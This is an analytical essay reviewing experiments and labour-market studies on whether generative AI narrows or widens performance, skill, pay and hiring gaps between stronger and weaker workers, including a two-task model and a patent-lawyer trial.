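Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to read a short report with a figure and a table, diagnose the problem, propose a solution and reply. A random half could use an assistant based on GPT-4.1 that already had the report. Participants could earn up to about 18 dollars, depending on performance. A language model graded the replies, with two-thirds of the grade for content and one-third for writing. Two economics students also graded a tenth of the replies without knowing who had used AI, and the correlation between their marks and the model's was above 0.9.

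The scores below are in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set to zero.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less educated | 0 | 1.242 | 1.242 |
| More educated | 0.548 | 1.382 | 0.834 |
| Gap | 0.548 | 0.139 | −0.408 |

The last figure is the interaction between AI and education. AI closed about three-quarters of the gap between more and less educated people, and less educated people with AI did much better than more educated people without it. The 95 per cent interval for the interaction runs from about −0.65 to −0.17, so AI clearly narrowed the gap, though the exact share it closed is uncertain. The remaining gap of 0.139 could be due to chance (p = 0.11).

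AI narrowed the gap in content as well as in writing. Without the assistant, 50 per cent of the less educated group and 65 per cent of the more educated group found the root cause of the problem. With it, 84 and 88 per cent did. Both groups also finished faster, but the more educated group saved slightly more time, a difference that was not significant.

Two design choices in the experiment make levelling more likely than in an ordinary job, where problems are rarely so neatly defined and workers have to give the software the background themselves. The researchers wanted a task that would separate the two groups without AI, so they piloted it until less educated people found it hard but manageable. They also loaded all the relevant information into the assistant beforehand, so participants didn't have to decide what to tell it. The estimated gains are probably too small, though, because about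 13 per cent of the group without the assistant seem to have used some other AI against instructions.

With AI, 13 per cent of the less educated group and 21 per cent of the more educated group scored in the top category, so most people in both groups could still have scored higher. There may be a slight ceiling effect, in which the gap narrows because top scorers can't improve further, but it can't account for most of the convergence.

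### What people did with the assistant

The chat logs help explain why a small gap may have remained. Among people who used the assistant, both education groups sent it about three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the parts of the task. The less educated were 10 percentage points more likely to paste its text into their reply unchanged. The more educated wrote more structured prompts and more often combined its text with their own.

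After submitting their replies, everyone answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher than those who had not. More educated participants who had used it scored 0.07 higher, a difference that was not significant. The gap between the education groups was 0.30 among people who had never had AI and 0.20 among those who had, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.40). The gap clearly narrowed only while people had the tool.

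People who relied heavily on the assistant wrote good replies whether or not they spent much time on the task. But on the follow-up questions, those who had spent longer than average scored 0.73, while those who had spent less scored 0.07. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory, because people who choose to spend longer may be more able or more motivated to begin with.

The data on the American support agents cover a longer period. The assistant occasionally crashed, so Brynjolfsson and his co-authors could examine how agents worked without it. Agents who had used it for a few months handled chats faster during a crash than they had before they got it, and the improvement grew with the length of exposure. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Crashes were rare and the estimates are noisy, but they suggest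 that some workers learned from the tool.

### British workers with ChatGPT

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), in *No Great Equalizer*, also compared people across education levels, and across occupations, but found no such levelling. In July 2023 they recruited 1,041 working-age people in the United Kingdom through the polling company YouGov. They encouraged a random 504 to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone improved a rude email full of mistakes, judged the persuasiveness of two texts about a universal basic income, and answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. GPT-4 marked the answers from 1 to 5.

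ChatGPT raised the average mark by 0.8 points on the email, 0.4 on the judgement task and 1.4 on the comprehension passage, and it saved time on all three. Gains were about equal for people with and without degrees, and for professionals or managers and people in other occupations.

In the 2023 draft on the British experiment, degree holders did better on all three tasks, but the difference was significant only on the comprehension passage. Cruces and colleagues are therefore nearly right that performance did not differ by education in the first place, leaving no gap for AI to narrow.

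With about a thousand people, the standard error of an interaction is roughly 0.12 standard deviations. The British experiment would probably have detected an equalising effect as large as the one in Argentina (0.41), but it had well under a 50% chance of detecting one half that size. Its results are therefore good evidence against a large equalising effect on those tasks, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

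The participants were also less varied than the country's population. YouGov had asked 34,211 people whether they had a ChatGPT account, and the researchers recruited only from the 5,350 who did. People without degrees who had an account by spring 2023 were probably more comfortable with technology than most others without degrees. If AI benefits less educated people only when they know how to use it, this sample would show more levelling than a typical one. If AI mainly supplies abilities they lack, the sample might show less.

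Younger people gained more from ChatGPT than older people. Without it, those aged 35 and under did about as well as those over 50, or slightly better. With it, the younger group led by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The age difference in gains was significant at the 5 per cent level on the comprehension passage but only at the 10 per cent level on the email. Having a degree did not explain the difference. This is the reverse of the pattern among support agents, where newer workers gained because the tool made up for their lack of experience. The younger group here had no such disadvantage, and they seem simply to have got more out of ChatGPT.

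Haslberger and colleagues also report that ChatGPT made marks less unequal overall on two of the three tasks. Their measure is the spread of marks divided by the average mark, which ChatGPT raised a great deal. On the comprehension passage this ratio fell from 50 to 46 per cent, but the average rose by 1.4 points on a scale with a maximum of 5, so the spread in points must have grown by more than a quarter.

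### Skill in using AI

If ordinary measures of ability don't predict who gains, skill at using AI might. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested this on 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, who spent at least three hours a day for three days teaching themselves how large language models work. One group could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the other could use anything except a language model. On the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group earned 56 per cent of the available points on average, and the other group earned 48 per cent.

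Students gained more from access to ChatGPT if they had more "AI interaction competence", the researchers' name for the ability to write good prompts, check the answers and refine them (p < 0.05). Beginners with this skill gained the most, while beginners without it gained much less. Neither grades nor pre-test scores significantly predicted how much students gained (p = 0.59 and p = 0.20). AI thus complemented this skill but showed no clear interaction with the usual academic ones.

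The idea is plausible and fits the Argentine chat logs, but this experiment gives it only limited support:

- Anand and Idan describe their measure inconsistently. They list it among the things students rated about themselves in a survey, but later say that they inferred it from students' behaviour.
- The exam was about language models, so students who were good at using them may also have known more about the subject. The skill measure correlated at 0.46 with scores on the test beforehand.
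- Twenty students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and nine out of the other. If weaker students were more likely to give up, the remaining groups are no longer comparable at each level of skill.
- A sample of 179 is very small for estimating interactions, whether with skill in using AI or with grades.

The exam also measured what students had learned from three days of study, while the other experiments mostly measured work people did with AI available.

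Some beginners in the ChatGPT group also got an outline of the topics to study and a suggested order. They averaged 45 per cent, against 38 per cent for beginners with ChatGPT alone, a difference significant only at the 10 per cent level. The outline helped most where skill in using AI was low, while an extra hour of study a day made no difference. If this holds up in larger samples, part of the advantage of skilled AI users is knowing what to ask next, and employers can give other workers that knowledge in a written outline.

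### What follows for output on a shared task

Benzell and Myers list ten experiments and rollouts that compare gains by skill, and AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers in seven of them. This count depends on which tasks researchers chose. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, more than 70 per cent of experimental studies use simple, well-defined tasks, on which beginners tend to benefit most. They add that some of the gains may come from people pasting in AI output unchanged. The evidence on complex tasks is mixed.

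The evidence suggests that weaker workers usually gain more output than stronger ones when they do the same well-defined task, the AI is good at it and everyone has access. In the Argentine experiment, less educated people also gained more than more educated people, but there was no such pattern in the British experiment. On work that requires people to judge advice or respond to an opponent, stronger performers have sometimes gained more.

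These results concern output rather than pay or hiring. Lichtinger stresses in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that juniors and seniors in real workplaces typically do different tasks.

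## Why do these experiments disagree?

In June 2025 *The Economist* attributed the mixed results to the difficulty of the work, with AI helping weaker performers on simple tasks and stronger ones on complex tasks. In Benzell and Myers's model, the effect instead depends on whether people who are good at one part of the job tend to be good at the rest, and on how AI's ability compares with theirs. The same AI tool can therefore narrow the gap between stronger and weaker workers in one group and widen it in another, and a better version of the tool can reverse the result for the same workers.

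### A job with two tasks

A job in the model consists of two tasks, and each worker has a fixed skill in each. In the simplest version,

output = √(skill1 × skill2)

Because the two skills multiply, an improvement in one task is worth more to someone who is good at the other. AI can do one of the tasks at capability A, and workers hand that task over if A is higher than their own skill at it. With AI available for task 1, output becomes √(max(skill1, A) × skill2).

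Suppose task 1 is drafting a document and task 2 is checking it. A strong worker has skills of 4 and 8 at these tasks, and a weak worker has skills of 1 and 2. The strong worker is better at both, so skill at drafting is positively correlated with skill at checking.

| AI's capability at drafting | Who uses it | Strong worker's output | Weak worker's output | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
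| No AI | Nobody | 5.66 | 1.41 | 4.24 | 4 |
| 4 | Weak worker | 5.66 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2 |
| 9 | Both | 8.49 | 4.24 | 4.24 | 2 |
| 16 | Both | 11.31 | 5.66 | 5.66 | 2 |

Until AI's capability reaches 4, only the weak worker has a reason to use it, so every improvement narrows the gap between the two workers. Above 4, both use it and their drafts are equally good. The strong worker is still better at checking and gains more from better drafts, so the gap widens as AI improves further. At a capability of 9, it is back to its original size.

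An experimenter who measured output in units would therefore find an interaction of −1.41 at AI capability 4, zero at capability 9 and +1.41 at capability 16. An experimenter who measured output in logs would find −0.69 at all three levels and conclude that AI substitutes for skill at each.

The steady ratio comes from the square-root formula. The general version of the model uses the constant-elasticity function, and σ now describes how easily good work on one task makes up for poor work on the other. At σ = 0.5, with the same two workers, the ratio falls from 4 to 2 as AI's capability rises to 4. It then climbs to about 2.6 at a capability of 9 and approaches 4 again as AI improves further. If σ is above 1, the ratio keeps falling towards 1. So even on the log scale, a result from a mediocre AI tool doesn't determine whether better AI will widen or narrow the gap between workers.

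The results for the American support agents seem to fit the second row of the table. The weakest agents gained and the best did not, as the model predicts when AI is better than the weak workers and no better than the strong ones. Roldán's debaters may be nearer the bottom rows. If ChatGPT could prepare a case better than any of the students, their relative gains would have depended on the rest of the contest, where they had to answer a live opponent. This is a guess, because nobody scored ChatGPT's cases against the students' own.

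### When skills do not go together

Now suppose the strong worker has a drafting skill of 4 and a checking skill of 1, while the weak worker has 1 and 2. They produce 2 and 1.41, a gap of 0.59. An AI checker of capability 1.5 checks better than the strong worker but worse than the weak one, so only the strong worker uses it. The strong worker's output rises to 2.45 and the gap widens to 1.04. Further improvements in AI checking widen the gap more.

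AI that drafts has the opposite effect on this pair. It helps the weak worker, who catches up when the AI's capability reaches 2 and then pulls ahead. At a capability of about 3.3, the gap is again 0.59, but with the initially weaker worker in the lead. A researcher who reported only the inequality in output would find no change, so Benzell and Myers recommend following individual workers over time.

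How closely skills go together depends on the skills and the type of work. Benzell and Myers grouped 1,618 Americans by the industry and occupation in which they later worked, and compared their mathematics and verbal scores on the SAT, a university admission test. The overall correlation between the two scores was 0.61. It was close to 0.8 in some areas, such as cleaning and food preparation, and between about 0.3 and 0.5 in legal services and the information sector. They found no industry or occupation where it was negative. Earlier studies put the correlation between cognitive and social skills at 0.1 to 0.7, but found a negative correlation between social and manual skills, from −0.4 to −0.6.

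Most of the AI experiments studied cognitive work, where people who are good at one skill tend to be good at others, and used AI that was better than the weakest participants but worse than the best. The model predicts levelling under these conditions, and Benzell and Myers think this may explain why most of the experiments find it. They expect the effect to reverse as AI approaches and then passes the best workers.

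Experiments inside a single firm may give different results because of how firms hire. An employer that hires on overall performance takes on some people who are excellent at one skill and ordinary at the other, and some who are the reverse, so the two skills can be negatively correlated among its staff even if they are positively correlated in the population. Benzell and Myers prove this for an extreme case in which the best workers all join the best firms and everyone in a firm has the same output. That case leaves no stronger and weaker colleagues to compare, but milder sorting would still pull the correlation down. This is a reason to doubt that a result from one selective consultancy or law firm holds for workers in general.

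The model doesn't let workers use the time they save on drafting to check more carefully. Benzell and Myers expect that allowing this would move the turning points but not remove them. The model also leaves out tasks that AI can never do, so the gap eventually disappears if AI improves evenly at both tasks. In a real job, the gap would come to reflect whatever AI still could not do.

Despite these simplifications, its main lesson for reading the experiments still holds: the sign of an interaction effect found with one AI model may differ with the next. To predict the next model's effect, a researcher needs to know each participant's skill at each task and the AI's score on the same scale. The usual measure, a single ranking of participants by past output, provides neither.

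### Do workers know when AI is better than they are?

The rule for handing over a task assumes that workers judge AI's ability correctly. If they did, access to AI could never make anybody's work worse. But in experiments, the struggling Kenyan business owners did worse with AI, as did the consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its abilities. Benzell and Myers concede that the assumption is "not innocuous" and that such results suggest biased beliefs.

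Mistaken beliefs can change the sign of the interaction while skills and AI stay the same. Go back to the workers with skills of 4 and 8, and 1 and 2:

- Suppose the AI checker has a capability of 1.5. Neither worker should use it, but the weak worker trusts it anyway. The weak worker's output falls from 1.41 to 1.22, and the gap widens from 4.24 to 4.43.
- Suppose the AI drafter has a capability of 9, but the strong worker doubts it and keeps drafting by hand. The gap is 1.41. If the strong worker also used it, the gap would be 4.24, the same as without AI.

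A study may therefore find levelling because experts ignored a tool that would have helped them. If they later decide to use it, the levelling disappears even though neither the tool nor anyone's skill has changed.

The effect of AI therefore also depends on whether workers believe they or AI are more likely to be right. A weak worker who knows their own limits hands the task over and gains, while an equally weak worker who thinks they are good at it does not. To test for this, a researcher could ask people how likely their own answers and AI's answers are to be right, compare those guesses with the actual scores, and interact access to AI with the accuracy of the guesses as well as with skill. Without such a measure, if better workers also make more accurate guesses, the AI × skill coefficient will include part of the effect of that accuracy.

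The evidence on how people handle AI output fits this account, though it is indirect. In Argentina, less educated participants more often pasted in the assistant's text unchanged. They may have trusted it too much, been in a hurry, or correctly guessed that it was better than their own. The Texas experiment found larger gains among students who were good at prompting and checking, but its measure of that skill was weak. Benzell and Myers treat using AI as a possible extra task in the job, and say the model's predictions become less clear-cut if people who are good at that task tend to be weak at the others.

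### Better drafts and better lawyers

The model also assumes that each worker's skills stay fixed, but months of using AI could raise or lower them. Most experiments can't detect this because they measure only what a person and a tool produce together. Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, measured how well practising US patent lawyers performed with AI and how skilled the same lawyers were without it.

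Patents suit this question because a patent's coverage depends on the exact wording of its claims, the sentences that define what it protects, and lawyers take years to learn to write good ones. According to *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the trial, the researchers invited 24 firms that regularly do patent work for Google, and 11 took part. The firms put forward 156 lawyers, and 133 completed the sign-up. Within each firm, the researchers grouped lawyers by experience and randomly gave two-thirds of each group access to an AI tool, so 90 lawyers had access and 43 did not.

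The tool was InFlow, an unreleased writing assistant from Google Labs. It could rewrite or insert text on request, comment on a draft from the viewpoint of an editor or an expert, and look for inconsistencies. Google updated it several times between May 2025 and February 2026, and switched its default chat model to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lawyers with access also got training and a library of prompts, so the trial measured the combined effect of the tool, training and prompts. The control group kept its usual legal software and got InFlow after the three months.

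All the lawyers then did three test tasks at their normal hourly rate. In two, they wrote part of a patent from an inventor's notes and drawings. In the third, they corrected a draft full of deliberate mistakes and could not use AI. The mistakes included words such as "must" and "essential", which can needlessly narrow what a patent covers. The lawyers also wrote five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses.

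| Task | Who could use AI | Lawyers who finished (without access / with access) | Effect of access, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, after about 10 days | Those with access | 35 / 70 | +0.34 |
| Harder draft, after about 90 days | Those with access | 31 / 67 | +0.38 |
| Correcting a flawed draft, after about 90 days | Nobody | 29 / 62 | Seniors +0.45, juniors no average gain |

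Two patent attorneys from a separate firm marked each piece of work without knowing who had AI. They scored enforceability, accuracy, completeness, clarity and "strategic ambiguity", which means keeping a claim broad without breaking the patent office's rules. The two markers' scores correlated at only 0.47 to 0.59. This noise spreads the scores out, which makes effects measured in standard deviations smaller, but it doesn't favour either group.

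Park reports that access to the tool improved the drafts of juniors (lawyers with less than seven years' experience) more than those of seniors. On drafting, AI therefore substituted for experience, as it had among support agents. But on the unaided task, seniors who had spent three months with the tool did better than seniors who had not, while juniors' average did not change. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and Rodchenko, adds that the juniors' scores split, with more strong results and more weak ones. Autor calls AI a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He thinks only people who already had a mental model of the work could build on that model while using the tool.

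### How much the trial can support

The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who finished the unaided task, 17 with access to AI and 7 without. With groups that small, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly 0.45 standard deviations, so the 95 per cent interval extends almost 0.9 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. The trial can't rule out that juniors gained as much as seniors did, or that they lost by the same amount.

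The same rough calculation for the 67 seniors gives a standard error of about 0.26, so their gain of 0.45 is a little under two standard errors from zero. Adjusting for firm and experience may make the actual estimates somewhat more precise. But the claim that AI widens differences in skill is about an interaction. If the juniors' average gain was exactly zero, the interaction is 0.45 with a standard error of about 0.5. The split in the juniors' scores is just as uncertain. With 7 people in the control group, the spread among juniors with access would need to be more than twice the control group's for a standard test to detect a difference.

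The lawyers corrected a flawed draft only once, at the end. The trial's registration, Autor (2025), *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, described plans for critiques of sample drafts in both rounds. Without an early score, we can't tell how much any one lawyer improved, and the comparison depends on random assignment having made the groups equally good at the start. That assumption is reasonable for groups of 90 and 43 people but poor for groups of 17 and 7. About a third of the lawyers also dropped out before the unaided task, though at nearly the same rate in both groups.

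The unaided task may also have favoured the seniors who had used InFlow. An AI model wrote the flawed draft, and three months of reading AI text could have made its typical faults easier to spot. Part of the 0.45 might therefore reflect familiarity with AI prose, which is a useful skill but narrower than legal judgement.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the 'China shock' tackles Gen Z's AI paradox*, reports that Google ran the trial and paid its direct costs, that all six of Autor's co-authors are Google employees, and that Autor is a visiting fellow at the company. The participating firms also earn money from Google. Google's representatives described the paper as independent research that Autor did as part of his fellowship. According to the registration, the researchers made the AI group twice as large as the control group partly to meet Google's goals for acquiring users.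 The registration allowed for up to 350 participants, more than twice as many as took part. An even split would have made better use of those who did.

These interests would push towards finding that the tool works, so the drafting results deserve more suspicion than the disappointing result for juniors. Outside attorneys marked the work blind, which is a good safeguard for both results. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that the trial tested one custom tool and that three months is too short to show what happens over a career.

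### Does experience decide who learns?

Other studies of what people can do after AI is taken away show no clear pattern by experience. Scientific American describes Polish doctors who had each performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. They began using an AI system that flags possible precancerous growths on the screen, but only on some days. Before the system arrived, they found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the rate was significantly lower on days without it. These experts appear to have got worse, although the comparison is over time, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the drop.

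Beginners have sometimes improved after using AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* describes a randomised trial in which law students who used AI early in a piece of legal analysis did better later on, even without it. Reyes reports a randomised experiment in which access to AI barely changed the quality of students' essays at first, but improved the style and relevance of the essays they wrote without it a week later. Students who had asked AI to explain things gained more, while those who had asked it to write the text produced better essays only while they had access. This last comparison is weaker than the others if students chose how to use AI, because the more motivated ones may have asked for explanations.

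One difference that fits all of these cases is whether people kept practising the skill that the researchers later tested. The endoscopy system did the spotting for the doctors, and they lost that skill. The patent lawyers had to judge every suggestion InFlow made, and seniors already judged drafts for a living. Juniors normally learn to judge drafts by writing them, and InFlow did some of that writing. The students in Reyes's experiment spent less time drafting and more time reading and searching. This explanation was formed after the results were known, and testing it would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to use the same tool in different ways.

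Novices' output with AI may be a poor guide to their future ability. *The AI Expertise Paradox* (2026), a commentary in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the early-career people whose output gains most may be the least prepared to lead their fields later. Employers often promote people based on early output, such as briefs written or patients treated, which is a weaker signal when AI supplies much of it. *Borrowed expertise* (2026), a Brookings commentary, contends that today's gains come mainly from experts who formed their judgement before AI existed. Both arguments go well beyond what a three-month trial can establish, and the law students' results are evidence against the pessimistic version.

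AI has also continued to improve at drafting since the trial. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* quotes current and former in-house lawyers at Google and Meta, who said at a conference that experienced attorneys in blind tests often prefer patents drafted by AI. This was their impression, and their companies sell AI. If they are right, patent drafting is moving towards the bottom rows of the two-task table, where everyone uses the same drafter and the gap between workers depends on checking skill. With AI of capability 9, the strong worker there produces 8.49 and the weak worker 4.24. If months with the tool also raised the strong worker's checking skill from 8 to 9 and left the weak worker's at 2, the strong worker would produce 9, and the gap would be wider than before AI arrived.

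## When individual workers use AI, do their pay and hiring depend on their skills?

Experiments can show who produces more with AI, but finding out who earns more or gets hired requires linking each worker's AI use to pay or hiring records, and few studies do this. The largest, from Denmark, found that using chatbots made no difference to pay on average, though its main estimates don't separate users by skill. A British study did separate them and found that the least qualified gained most, but it compared different people at a single point in time, so other differences between those who use AI and those who don't could explain the result. The evidence on hiring is somewhat better. On Freelancer.com, an AI tool narrowed the differences between applicants' cover letters, and employers then gave the letters less weight.

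### Danish pay before and after ChatGPT

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied 11 occupations in which chatbots can save time, including teachers, accountants, software developers and office clerks. They surveyed workers in late 2023 and late 2024, with about 25,000 complete responses each time, and linked the answers to official monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024. They then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation whose employers did not encourage chatbot use.

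After allowing for age, gender and experience, users earned about 9 per cent more than non-users if their employers encouraged chatbots and 4 per cent more if not. But both gaps already existed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The difference-in-differences estimate, which captures only what changed afterwards, was close to zero for earnings, hours and hourly wages. The researchers can rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2 per cent two years after the release. That limit comes from a version of the estimate that subtracts users' slightly faster pay growth before ChatGPT. Without that adjustment, the month-by-month estimates rule out only changes above 3 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), put the limit at 1 per cent.

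Humlum and Vestergaard tested whether most users' light use of the tools could explain this result. They looked separately at people who used chatbots daily, people who had started within a year of ChatGPT's release, and people who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use. They also looked at users whose employers encouraged chatbots, supplied one and trained staff. They found no detectable change in pay in any of these groups or in any of the 11 occupations, although the estimates for single occupations are much less precise. Pay had some room to change, since most workers in these occupations negotiate with their employers every year.

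### What a zero average leaves open

In the interaction regression set out earlier, the average effect of AI is b1 + b3 times the average skill, where b3 is the interaction coefficient. This average can be zero even when b3 is not. Suppose AI raises pay by 3 per cent for the lower-skilled half of users and lowers it by 3 per cent for the other half. The average effect is zero, but the higher-skilled half's pay has fallen by about 6 per cent relative to the lower-skilled half's.

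If AI lowers nobody's pay, the Danish result limits how much its effect on pay can differ by skill. The average gain was at most 2 per cent, so a group making up half of all users can have gained at most 4 per cent on average, even if the other half gained nothing. A group making up a tenth of users could have gained 20 per cent. The result therefore counts against large pay gains for lower-skilled users as a whole, but not against large gains for a few of them.

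Humlum and Vestergaard also asked workers directly, and 97.7 per cent of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. They take this as a sign that large gains and losses are not cancelling out. The answers are less useful for ruling out small effects, because individual earnings vary so much for other reasons. Even after allowing for workers' characteristics, earnings changes in the Danish records have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points, so few people would notice a 2 per cent change due to AI.

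The Danish survey could easily miss an interaction as large as the one estimated for America. Its upper limit of 2 per cent implies a standard error of at most about 1 per cent. Comparing two equal halves of the users doubles that to as much as 2 per cent, and with an error that large, a study reliably detects only differences of 5 or 6 per cent or more. Levy Yeyati and his co-authors estimate a fall of 0.55 log points in the American return to each year of schooling, which comes to 2.2 log points between workers four years of schooling apart.

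In most experiments weaker workers save the most time, so they should be well represented among the heavy users who save over an hour a day. If extra output were raising pay, pay gains should have appeared first in this group. They did not, which suggests that any effect of chatbots on output had not yet reached pay, either because of how firms set wages or because workers overestimate their time savings.

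These records also end early in the adoption of AI. The share of US workers using AI for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 45 per cent in May 2026, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, and the tools have improved a great deal since the records ended.

### Young workers and newcomers

The Danish results most relevant to experience are about hiring and job changes. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen in several of the exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compared workplaces that encourage chatbots with those that don't, and found that young workers' share of employment had not fallen faster where chatbots were encouraged. They can rule out a change of more than a third of a percentage point in that share, which started at about 8 per cent. Since 43 per cent of workplaces encourage chatbots, they calculate that encouragement can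 explain at most 0.14 points of an overall fall of about 0.6.

That calculation assumes that the employer's policy matters, not the number of users. But 41 per cent of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to promote them, against 76 per cent where the employer only encouraged use, so the comparison covers a difference in use of at most about 35 points. If the number of users matters instead, the effect of going from no users to all users could be nearly three times the stated limit, or roughly one percentage point, which is large enough to account for much of the fall. The published limit is therefore less strict than it appears, but it is still informative because encouragement is probably a better guide than the number of users to whether managers are reorganising hiring around AI.

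Occupation was the only outcome that changed. The researchers counted the hours each person worked in the occupation that person held in December 2024. Someone who left a shop job for IT support in 2023 would count as working zero hours before the move and their full hours after it. By the end of 2024, this measure had risen by about 4 per cent of a full-time job for chatbot users relative to non-users. The rise was clearest in IT support and less clear in clerical work, where newcomers need no licence and can choose their own tools. It was absent among teachers and accountants, who need years of formal training.

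AI users who changed occupation moved into better-paid ones on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. But they were too few to raise users' average pay by much. If an extra 4 in 100 users had switched and each had gained 12 per cent, users' average pay would have risen by about half a per cent, well below the 2 per cent limit.

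This fits the idea that AI substitutes for experience in an occupation and so lets people enter it sooner. But the 12 points come from a comparison with all employed Danes, most of whom did not change occupation, and people who do change often move for higher pay, whether or not they use a chatbot. It is also unclear which came first, because people may start using chatbots because they are new to an occupation. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this, but think the flat trend before ChatGPT points to a real effect. The flat trend is weaker evidence than it seems. If people in their first two years in an occupation are more inclined to use chatbots than people who joined in 2021, the chart would be flat before late 2022 and rise afterwards even if chatbots helped nobody to move.

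### The British result

In *Artificial intelligence technologies and employee pay in the United Kingdom*, Schulz, Valizade and Stuart (2025) tested whether the link between AI and pay depends on skill. They surveyed 6,000 workers in May and June 2023 and analysed the 5,460 who were not self-employed. Respondents placed their pay in one of six bands and rated how often they worked with AI, from "never" to "always". The rating averages two questions, one on AI software and one on AI-powered equipment, including robots, so it covers much more than chatbots.

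The researchers fitted a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees and doesn't assume straight-line relationships. Among people with degrees, pay rose slightly with AI use. Among people with lower qualifications, pay was higher only for those who used AI most or all of the time, and the increase was largest for people with no qualifications. Grouping workers by the skill level of their occupation instead produced much the same pattern. By the usual definition, AI substitutes for formal qualifications here, because the pay advantage of having them is smaller among heavy AI users.

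Institutions also seemed to matter, as less qualified AI users earned more in sectors where employers inform, consult or negotiate with staff over pay. However, the "matched employer-employee data" behind this result link workers to employers only indirectly. Schulz and his co-authors didn't know who employed each worker, so they assigned each one the average answers of employers in the same industry, region and size class.

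The most striking finding, the rise in pay for unqualified workers who used AI heavily, rests on roughly a hundred people at most, each of whom reported a pay band rather than an amount. The group is this small because fewer than a tenth of the sample had no qualifications, judging from the average and spread of the qualification scores, and only about a fifth of all workers used AI often or always. Less skilled workers also used it less.

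### Could selection produce the British result?

Differences in which firms give AI to their workers can easily make its effect on pay appear to depend on skill, even if it has no effect. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI doesn't change anyone's pay, and that half the workers in each skill group are at firms that pay 25 per cent more than the others. Lower-skilled workers earn £12 or £15 an hour, and graduates £24 or £30. Only the better-paying firms give AI to lower-skilled staff, and only to a fifth of them, while graduates use it equally often at all firms. Lower-skilled users then earn £15 on average and non-users £13.33, a gap of 12.5 per cent. Graduates average £27 whether they use AI or not. A researcher with data from a single date would conclude that AI raises the pay of lower-skilled workers and has no effect on graduates' pay.

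The example works only if AI use is less common among less skilled workers and more closely tied to having a good employer. The first condition holds in the United States. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* that nearly 50 per cent of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work in December 2024, against about 20 per cent of those who had finished high school or had some college education. Schulz and colleagues found a gradient in the same direction in Britain. They also acknowledge that better-paying firms may simply be more likely to buy AI.

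Differences between jobs are a further problem. The British model controls for four broad skill levels, one of which includes care workers, sales staff, secretaries and machine operators. An unqualified person who works with AI all day may well be running automated machinery in a factory, so the comparison could reflect factory pay.

Even within an occupation, the workers who use AI are not a random group. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), found that in most occupations fewer than half of American workers use AI, so people doing similar work often make different choices. In a December 2025 survey of nearly 2,000 Americans, described by Washington University in St. Louis, the best predictor of adoption was whether people saw AI as a way to learn skills useful for their careers. People who see AI that way might have got ahead without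 using it.

The Danish study suggests that results like the British one may not hold when researchers follow the same people over time. In Denmark, too, users earned more at any given date, but all of that gap predated ChatGPT. In the British study, heavier use was associated with a move from the second pay band towards the third, which Schulz and his co-authors value at 14.7 per cent, several times the Danish limit. The two studies don't strictly contradict each other, because the British one includes robots, older kinds of AI and manual workers, whom the Danish one leaves out. Still, the British pattern is better treated as a hypothesis to test with several years of pay records than as an estimate of AI's effect on pay.

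Even if the British estimate were right, the pay gap between education groups could still widen, because it depends on how many people in each group use AI as well as on how much each user gains. For example, suppose AI raised pay by 5 per cent for less educated users and 3 per cent for highly educated users. If 20 per cent of the less educated group and 50 per cent of the highly educated group used it, average pay would rise by 1 per cent in the first group and 1.5 per cent in the second.

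### Cover letters and what employers can infer

As an earlier section described, Freelancer.com's AI letter tool helped weaker writers more. The score for how closely a letter matched the job post rose by about 0.032 for a writer one standard deviation below average and by about 0.010 for a writer one standard deviation above (interaction −0.0112). This interaction covers only the letters, and applicants' prospects also depend on how employers read them.

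An employer can't observe ability directly, but tailoring a letter to a particular job takes effort, which is easier or more worthwhile for able applicants. A tailored letter is therefore evidence of ability even if the job involves no writing. Economists call this a signal, after a 1973 model by Michael Spence. Suppose (the figures are invented) that half of all applicants are able, and that 80 per cent of the able and 30 per cent of the others write tailored letters. The chance that the writer of a tailored letter is able is then 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3), or 73 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for a generic letter. If everyone then gets AI and the shares writing tailored letters rise to 90 and 80 per cent, the chances become 53 and 33 per cent. Most applicants now send tailored letters, and the employer learns little from them, because 53 per cent is barely above the 50 per cent chance for any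 applicant.

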